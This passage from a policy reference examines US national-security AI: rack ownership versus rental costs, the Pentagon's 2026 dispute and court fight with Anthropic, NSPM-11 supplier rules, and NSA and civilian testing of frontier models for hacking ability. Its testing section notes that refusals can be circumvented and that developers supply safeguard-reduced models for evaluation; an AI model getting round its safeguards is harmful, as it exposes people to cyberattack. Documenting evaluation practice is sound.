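Neither version of the Grace Blackwell rack has an official list price. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, cites analysts' estimates of about $3.9 million for the GB200 rack, the version in the earlier examples. The electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and the allowance of 14 percent extra power for cooling and other overheads come from a cost model by the research group Epoch AI. The staff cost is an assumption.

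| Item | Cost over four years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | $3.9 million | Estimated purchase price |
| Electricity | $0.4 million | 137 kilowatts, running constantly |
| Staff | $2.0 million | Assumed: two cleared engineers at $250,000 a year each |
| Total | $6.3 million | Excludes the building, repairs, interest and resale value |

A rack has 72 chips, so it provides about 2.52 million chip-hours in four years. If the agency kept every chip constantly busy, each chip-hour would cost about $2.50. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a similar cost of $2.31 per chip-hour for a very large cloud company that owns the newer version of the rack.

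Rental prices vary much more. SemiAnalysis gives a retail rate of $5.00 per chip-hour for the newer rack, while Spheron reports that CoreWeave charges $10.50 for the older one. Both are commercial prices, and prices for classified computing are probably higher.

The break-even point is the hourly cost of owning divided by the rental price. At a rental price of $5.00, the agency must keep the rack busy for 50 percent of all hours before owning is cheaper. At $10.50, it must keep the rack busy for 24 percent.

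These results depend heavily on how long the rack stays useful. An agency might want to replace a working rack after two years because the newest models no longer run on it. It would then have to spread the purchase price over half as many hours:

| Useful life | Total cost of owning | Cost per chip-hour if always busy | Break-even at $5.00 rent | Break-even at $10.50 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
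| 4 years | $6.3 million | $2.50 | 50% | 24% |
| 3 years | $5.7 million | $3.01 | 60% | 29% |
| 2 years | $5.1 million | $4.04 | 81% | 39% |
| 1 year | $4.5 million | $7.13 | Never | 68% |

Epoch AI finds the same effect on a larger scale. In its model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven.

If analysts use a rack for ten hours a day, five days a week, it is busy at most 30 percent of the time. Over four years, owning it would cost more than renting at $5.00 but less than renting at $10.50. With a two-year life, owning would cost more than renting at either price. Running less urgent work at night would make owning more competitive.

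#### Buildings, staff and changing rents

The calculation favors owning because it leaves out the building, power supply and networking, for which the earlier estimate in this reference allowed another $4 million per rack. Adding all of that to the four-year cost raises the break-even points to 82 and 39 percent. This overstates the cost of owning, because a good building outlasts its first set of chips.

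Commercial data centers are cheaper. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts everything except the computing hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $1.7 million per rack. At that cost, the break-even points are 63 and 30 percent. A classified building would probably fall between the two.

Staff make up almost a third of the cost of owning a single rack. If the same two engineers could look after ten racks, the break-even points, excluding the cost of the building, would fall to 36 and 17 percent. A small agency should therefore share a site with others before it buys a rack of its own.

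The table also holds rents constant for four years. If the $5.00 rate fell by 20 percent a year, it would average $3.69 and the break-even point would rise from 50 to 68 percent. But rents can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes "surge pricing" in the rental market, including for the older H100. An owner avoids these increases, and the demand for H100s suggests that chips can stay valuable for longer than the yearly release of new chips implies.

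The largest uncertainty is whether an agency can rent by the hour. On a secret network, it may have to reserve chips around the clock to be sure of getting them. At the earlier assumption of $10 per chip-hour, reserving a rack for one year costs $6.3 million, as much as owning one for four years, excluding the building. Owning would then be much cheaper however busy the rack was, unless it became obsolete very quickly.

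Agencies still have good reasons to pay more to rent. They may need the compute before they could finish a building to house it, or lack the money to buy the machines outright. The provider also takes on much of the work of running and securing the machines.

### Could agencies wait for AI to get cheaper?

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that an agency might save money by waiting a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

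In the earlier example, having 500 officers summarize supply reports cost $500,000 a year. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, the same work would cost about $38,000 the following year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would reduce the bill to between $50,000 and $100,000.

These estimates describe the price of an ability that AI already has. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to less than 5-fold a year after two years. An agency that always wants the newest model keeps paying the high initial price.

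It may also use more computation for each job. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year, a much slower decline than Roodman and Bye found. Measured per completed task, these prices stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The two findings are compatible because Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index covers the wider market, where buyers often move to better models that generate more text. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

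Classified users may see less of the decline, because some of it comes from newer chips and competition between suppliers, both of which are scarce on secret networks. Better software and smaller models can help an agency get more from the machines it already has, but they must pass security review first.

Waiting for costs to fall makes sense for work that will be just as useful next year, such as translating an archive, but it makes little sense for work with a deadline, such as analyzing an intercept that could reveal an attack. Falling costs are a better reason to delay buying chips than to delay building data halls. If a hall takes 18 months to build, an agency that waits for AI to get cheaper before starting construction will have to wait another 18 months to use it.

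### Would smaller models be enough?

Many agencies could do more with the chips they have by using smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so an agency would not need a special contract with the developer, though it would still have to check the license and the model's security.

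An H100 has more memory than a consumer chip, so Central Command's 28 H100s could run at least 28 copies of a model that fits on one consumer chip. They could run only two copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Twenty-eight copies of the smaller model should be enough for a lot of routine translation, sorting and summarizing.

A year's lag matters more in areas where new models have suddenly improved, such as finding software flaws. Benchmark scores may also hide weaknesses in long investigations, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

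An agency could divide the work between the two kinds of model. If it collects 100,000 messages a day, a small model could read them all and pass the 2,000 most interesting to a frontier model, cutting the frontier model's reading by 98 percent. The small model might discard an important message, but analysts could estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of the rejected messages to the frontier model.

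### How would an agency combine the options?

An agency might need ten racks day and night, another 20 during office hours, and 30 more for two weeks a year when there is a crisis. It should probably own the first ten, or lease them for several years, because they are always busy. The next 20 are busy about 30 percent of the time, so the choice depends on the rent, the building and how much night work the agency can find.

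The last 30 racks are the hardest to provide. Owning them would cost about $189 million over four years. Renting them only for the two weeks of crisis each year would cost about $30 million over the same period, at $10.50 per chip-hour, but no provider is likely to keep 30 accredited racks idle for the other 50 weeks at that price. The agency would have to pay a standby fee, which could remove most of the saving.

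A cheaper plan is to buy six spare racks, following the 20 percent rule in the 2021 blueprint, and keep all 36 busy with work that can wait. In a crisis, the agency would suspend that work and move any unclassified tasks to commercial machines under a priority agreement. It would still have 24 fewer racks than it wanted, so its leaders would need to decide in advance which analysts could use the frontier model first.

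## Once the hardware exists, who decides which agency may use which model?

Several parties share the decision. A developer chooses which uses its contract will allow, the defense secretary can ban a supplier from the Pentagon, the White House can grant exceptions, and courts can overturn a ban. In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude from classified networks where it was already in use, because it and the company could not agree on which military uses to allow. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, got White House permission to keep using Anthropic's technology, but parts of the agency lost access to the company's newest model in June after a separate government order.

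### What did Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about?

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Anthropic's 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon, so by early 2026 the chips, buildings and security approvals were in place. The Pentagon used Claude to analyze intelligence in Maven, a system run by Palantir, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in March that the military was also using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran.

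Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic's position is that Claude is not ready for safe use in either, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" of the technology for "all lawful purposes", a request Anthropic refused.

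Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If so, the two limits would have restricted little of the Pentagon's ordinary work. They mattered more in borderline cases. For example, an officer might buy a commercial database of phone locations covering a million Americans, then ask a model to find everyone who visited a certain address. US agencies have bought such data without a warrant and consider this legal, but Anthropic might call it mass surveillance. The company could object under its own terms, but an "any lawful use" clause would leave the decision to the government's lawyers.

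### The ban and the companies that replaced Anthropic

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until February 27 to back down. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, the Pentagon's biggest cloud supplier and a major investor in Anthropic, to cut commercial ties with the company.

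Hegseth also gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon therefore planned to rely on Claude until about the end of August while calling its maker a security risk. This makes the risk look less urgent than Hegseth suggested, although the military could hardly have removed the model overnight during a war.

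OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted use for any lawful purpose but said it could install technical guardrails to uphold its safety principles. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged the Pentagon not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and said OpenAI also did not want its technology used for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons. OpenAI later had to amend the deal. Altman said he should not have rushed something that "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

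Anthropic and OpenAI wanted similar protections but sought them in different ways. Anthropic relied on a contract term, which would make a forbidden use a breach even if Claude could do the task. OpenAI's contract allows every lawful use, but the company's guardrails may stop the model from carrying out some requests. The Pentagon can read a contract term before it signs, but it may learn what a guardrail blocks only when an officer's request fails, unless it tests the model thoroughly first.

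The eight technology companies that signed the Pentagon's May agreements on classified networks also accepted "any lawful use" terms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems.

### Why did two courts reach opposite conclusions?

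Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) identifies them in its appeal brief as section 3252 of Title 10, a Pentagon purchasing law, and section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from a 2018 act on supply-chain security. The company challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California, together with Trump's order. It took its challenge to the section 4713 designation directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

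| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Could the Pentagon keep removing Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California | Temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's order | Yes, under the second designation |
| April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation | Yes |
| August 27 | California | Ruled against the first designation and related actions | Yes, under the second designation |
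| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation, 2 to 1 | Yes |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She called the record "slim" even after the government had submitted the documents meant to justify its actions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). At a July hearing, she had said that the record had "gotten worse for the government" over time, according to Fortune (2026).

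The appeals judges deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

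The wording of the laws may explain part of the difference. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will do so, which makes it easier to include an American company. The government treated the cases as separate, telling the appeals court in September that Lin's decision did not affect the other designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

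Government lawyers also argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has trouble evaluating them. This is a real problem, because a developer could train a new version to refuse certain military tasks, and an agency might not notice until it needed those tasks done. But the argument applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the Pentagon was adopting at the time, so it is a better reason to test every model than to ban one supplier.

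#### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to reconsider the September ruling. Frazier (2026) criticizes the judges in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, and argues that Congress's words point to different threats. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

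The court had not announced a decision by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A complete court victory would remove a damaging supply-risk label from Anthropic and make the company eligible for Pentagon work again, but it would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks. Hegseth or a later secretary would still have to want its products. Anthropic's own lawyer argued that the government can simply not buy a model that fails to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

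### Did the Pentagon stop using Claude by October?

The Pentagon missed its first deadline, at the end of August, but appears to have met the second, at the end of September, or missed it by a few days. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. On October 5, just over seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

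*Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, confirmed this on CBS later in the month and said the change had not disrupted operations. Sankar was in a good position to know, but Palantir is a Pentagon contractor with an interest in describing its work as a success. The Pentagon has not published a list of the systems it changed.

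Replacing a model took much longer than loading a new one onto a server, which can take minutes. In March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing the products in use in Iran. A new model often needs different instructions to produce the same kind of report, so engineers have to adjust and test the software around it, and security officials have to review the result.

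Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was a leading official on the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had good reason to praise the replacements, and he gave no test results. It is unclear which ChatGPT version Maven uses. If the newest versions need Grace Blackwell chips, the Pentagon either has some on a classified network or is using a version that runs on older chips.

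### Which models can most Pentagon staff use?

Most staff use AI through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website for unclassified work. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan. On August 31, 2026, it added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot. All three have Impact Level 5 approval, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

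About 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff have used GenAI.mil, and around 500,000 use it almost every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) attributes these figures to James Mazol, Michael's deputy, who said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump returned to office in January 2025. This growth shows that the Pentagon can spread AI very quickly on unclassified networks, where it can use far more of the commercial chip supply than on classified ones.

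The tools may still be much weaker than their commercial versions. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. But another official said earlier in 2026 that staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents. The two officials may mean different things by "agent", which some products use for a chatbot with saved instructions.

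Mazol said the Pentagon plans to extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, and to special access programs, which have even tighter restrictions. At the same conference, Stanley said AI was being put into everything and that this scared him, mainly because "we don't have the capacity". If half a million people wanted to use AI on classified networks every day, they would need far more chips than the Pentagon is known to have there.

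### How did the NSA keep using Anthropic's technology?

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, less than two months after the ban. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss how the government might use Mythos. By the end of the month, White House officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. One person involved called it a way to "save face and bring em back in", according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

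In May, officials said that Wiles had authorized the NSA to continue using an Anthropic model because of the chip shortage. Anthropic and the government were also finalizing a classified contract, with terms that differed from those the Pentagon had demanded:

| | Pentagon's demand | Planned NSA contract |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause | Yes | No |
| Ban on using the model on Americans' data | Not as a contract term | Yes |
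| Status | Anthropic refused | Close to final in May 2026; signing not public |

The NSA could accept the limit more easily than the military could, because the law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad. The officials said White House staff did not consider "any lawful use" necessary for intelligence agencies and wanted the contract to be a template for other companies, including OpenAI, whose Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA.

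This weakens the Pentagon's case somewhat. If one part of the department can do highly sensitive work under a developer's limits, such limits are not always unworkable. However, the planned contract seems to have dealt mainly with surveillance, and the NSA does not fire weapons, so its experience is weak evidence of whether a combat unit could accept Anthropic's other limit.

#### The loss of Mythos 5 in June

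On June 12 Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for all customers. The government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A week later, some NSA analysts learned they would lose access too. The agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

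The NSA's "red teams" try to break into the government's own networks to find weaknesses. An official told The Economist's defense editor that these teams had a separate route to Mythos, could use it only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for security organizations, and had lost that access. Senator Mark Warner had said earlier that month that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours, but the same official said Warner had misunderstood a briefing about authorized tests. Under either account, the NSA appears to have lost a tool it was using to find flaws in its own defenses.

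Anthropic was willing to supply the model and Wiles had approved its technology for the NSA, but an export rule aimed at foreigners interrupted the work. It is unclear whether the NSA has since regained Mythos 5 or received a later version, or how the September court ruling affects the agency. The BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, but it is unclear whether that includes the NSA.

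### What rules did NSPM-11 set for suppliers?

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, while the Pentagon was still replacing Claude. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until October 3 to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

In September, Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, whoever made it, because the leading company might change every month. A command with two approved models can also switch immediately if one supplier leaves. But each extra model needs memory and its own security review. In the earlier example, three models with a trillion parameters each would take up less than a quarter of one Grace Blackwell rack's memory, while they would need three separate H200 servers. Having several suppliers is therefore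 cheaper for agencies that already have the newest hardware.

#### No "kill switch"

Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their staff depend on, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer cannot remotely switch off its model on an isolated network, but it could still withhold the next version or change how that version behaves. The rule would make more difference on GenAI.mil and other unclassified services.

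It is unclear whether the rule also forbids limits like Anthropic's, because NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". Nguyen and Horowitz describe the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. But a company that insists on a limit before signing a contract has not disabled anything. Unless the government approved them in advance, OpenAI's guardrails might be closer to what the rule forbids, since a model that refuses an order does "prevent use".

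The rule covers companies and adversaries, but not the government. One week after Trump signed it, the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result of the government's export order.

#### Ending contracts and granting waivers

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid it by supplying its model through Palantir. An agency can end a contract "for default" if the company broke it, or "for convenience" if the company did nothing wrong, though the agency must then usually pay for work already done.

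The head of an agency can grant a waiver for up to one year if national security requires it, for example to meet an urgent operational need or to test a model. Trump did not say whether the agency could renew it. Agency heads must report each waiver to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public. The NSA's use of Anthropic's models could continue under such a waiver without anyone outside the government knowing.

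### Who can use what in December 2026?

The table gives the latest public information, some of which dates from May.

| Body | Network | Models available | Basis for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon staff using GenAI.mil | Unclassified, Impact Level 5 | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok | Pentagon deals with the companies; full terms not public |
| Military commands, including Maven users | Classified; level for each model not public | ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, versions not public; Claude removed | "Any lawful use" agreements; full terms not public |
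| NSA | Classified; details not public | An Anthropic model in May; current models not public | White House permission; final Anthropic contract not public; no OpenAI contract in May |
| CIA | Classified, mainly on Amazon's cloud | Not public; newest ChatGPT versions unavailable in May | Not public |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Classified, on the Venado supercomputer | OpenAI reasoning models; current version not public | Partnership between Los Alamos and OpenAI |

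Microsoft also offers GPT-5.2 in its secret and top-secret clouds, but has not said which agencies use it there.

### Should the government decide every lawful use?

The main argument for "any lawful use" is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how the military fights, while a company's executives answer to its owners. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not Anthropic's board. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. It objects to a supplier of essential technology controlling lawful military uses, because commanders cannot be certain what the supplier will allow. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

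The uncertainty could matter in combat. A ship's crew might have 30 seconds to respond to 40 incoming drones and boats, some of them carrying people. A system that picks targets and fires at them by itself might save the ship, but it might also count as a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The captain would not have time to ask Anthropic's lawyers whether the contract allows its use. A precise contract could settle this case in advance, but the two sides would struggle to foresee every case like it.

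The opposing argument is that a developer has usually seen more of its model's failures than a customer has, and that a model can be too unreliable for a use that is legal. "Lawful" may also be a weak limit on secret work, since the government's lawyers interpret the law and outsiders rarely learn enough to challenge them. In NSPM-11, Trump told the defense secretary to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. That directive is department policy, so a secretary can loosen it without a vote in Congress.

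EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that Trump's memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but an agency that accepted a broad reading of the law could comply and still do things that many Americans would call mass surveillance.

A developer's limits work only if the customer cannot switch to another supplier. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company opposed, but the military can still pursue those uses with other models, subject to any guardrails their developers install. With several suppliers on each network, the Pentagon will find it even easier to drop the next company that objects.

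#### Rules made by Congress

A law would avoid this problem by applying to every agency and supplier. In the Council on Foreign Relations essays, Nguyen argues that the authority to set these limits belongs with Congress, which could turn the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into a legal guarantee. A statute could also define terms such as "fully autonomous" once, so that companies and agencies would not have to negotiate their own definitions in secret. A critic quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) warned that "regulating by contract" gives the agency negotiating the contract a huge amount of power.

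Congress is slow, however, and a definition written in 2026 might fit the weapons of 2029 poorly. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring regular reviews. Horowitz worries that parts of the administration may not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. A law would still give courts and inspectors a clearer standard than "any lawful use", especially for surveillance with data the government buys. For autonomous weapons, where the technology changes faster, Congress could require human approval for attacks on people and let the Pentagon propose narrow exceptions, such as defending a ship.

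## Who has the compute to test frontier models for national security?

The NSA leads the US government's testing of frontier models for dangerous hacking abilities. It probably has a larger amount of secure compute for this than any other tester, but it publishes no figures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on a budget of about $10 million a year. Developers take part in both agencies' testing voluntarily. A Senate bill would require them to give the NSA their models before release, but it appears to have gone no further than a committee.

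### Why does testing take so much compute?

To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers build a practice network and let the model attack it as an agent, sometimes for hours. A model that fails once may succeed on its next attempt, so testers repeat each task many times. They then repeat the whole set for each new version of the model.

Testers also need copies of the models with weaker safeguards. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a determined user may get around the refusal. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards to the civilian center for its national security tests.

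Suppose a test has 200 hacking tasks, the testers run each one 20 times, and each run takes 5 million tokens. That is 20 billion tokens for one version of a model and 80 billion for four. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, testing four versions costs $800,000. Assuming a Grace Blackwell rack handles 20,000 tokens a second, one rack would take 46 days to test all four versions, so testers with 30 days would need two racks.

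The government does not always need its own computers to test a model. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), "access" can mean using a model through a service the company controls or installing a copy inside a government system. When the company runs the service, it also provides the compute, which works well for tests on practice networks built from public software. But to learn whether a model could break into a real classified system, or whether it contains secret information about weapons, testers need a copy on accredited machines.

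During the chip shortage in the spring of 2026, the intelligence agencies could not run their own tests on the newest models. An agency without suitable machines must accept the developer's results or ask another agency to run the test. The developer knows its model best, but it wants to sell the model and does not know the government's secrets.

### The voluntary program under Executive Order 14409

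The Trump administration at first left developers largely alone. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the administration's change of mind partly to concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks after Anthropic revealed Mythos. On June 2, 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

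Trump gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to design the program. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities, after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

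"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer could offer less time. With only a week, the testers in the example would need seven racks instead of two.

Trump ruled out using the program to create a mandatory license for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. The program also covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

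In August the White House told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA can still test these models without permission once they are public. But it gets no early warning, and a developer cannot recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already copied.

#### Has the program started?

The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). The text was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

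A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers. Companies that have read the rules can plan their releases around them, while smaller rivals have to guess. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but officials then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

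The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, so his remarks are not evidence that the program is running.

Developers may feel pressure to cooperate with testing even when it is voluntary. The June export order against Mythos 5 was compulsory, though officials later lifted the restrictions. The government separately asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer might reasonably conclude that cooperating early is safer than risking a sudden order after launch.

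### How do the NSA and the civilian center compare?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 order by President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it.

| | NSA | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Pentagon | Commerce |
| Mandate | Helps design the classified hacking test; its director decides which models are "covered" | Tests models before and after release, by agreement with developers |
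| Staff for testing | Secret | No public figure |
| Budget for testing | Secret | About $10 million a year |
| Compute for testing | Secret; short of the newest chips in spring 2026 | No public figure |
| Public results | None known from the new program | Some, until officials reportedly paused them in June 2026 |

The $10 million comes from a letter in which House members (2026) asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. At the commercial rents given earlier, one Grace Blackwell rack costs $3.2 million to $6.6 million a year, or roughly a third to two-thirds of the center's budget. If developers let the center use their machines, it can test far more than its budget would allow, but it then depends on them for the compute as well as the model.

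Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget nevertheless proposed cutting NIST's overall funding, according to MeriTalk. When the center announced new testing agreements in May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that its previous director was reportedly pushed out after four days.

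The center's role shrank further after the executive order. Officials told it to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The center had published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Budd argued that such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let the center work alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

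The case for putting the NSA in charge is that it knows the most about real attacks. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. The New York Times reported in August that the agency was evaluating whether Mythos could find weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that discovers a powerful new attack while testing a model may want to keep it for its own use, even though the public would be safer if software companies fixed the flaw.

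CISA, whose mission is purely defensive, could balance this. But the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group.

A second objection is that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, though they might need new chips. They depend for money on contracts with the Pentagon and other agencies, not on AI developers, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

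### Is the NSA spending billions on testing?

A September 2026 account attributed to The Washington Sun put the NSA's spending on AI testing that year at billions of dollars, mostly for compute. The original article does not appear to be readily available, so it is hard to tell who supplied the figure or what counted as testing. No public budget document seems to confirm the figure.

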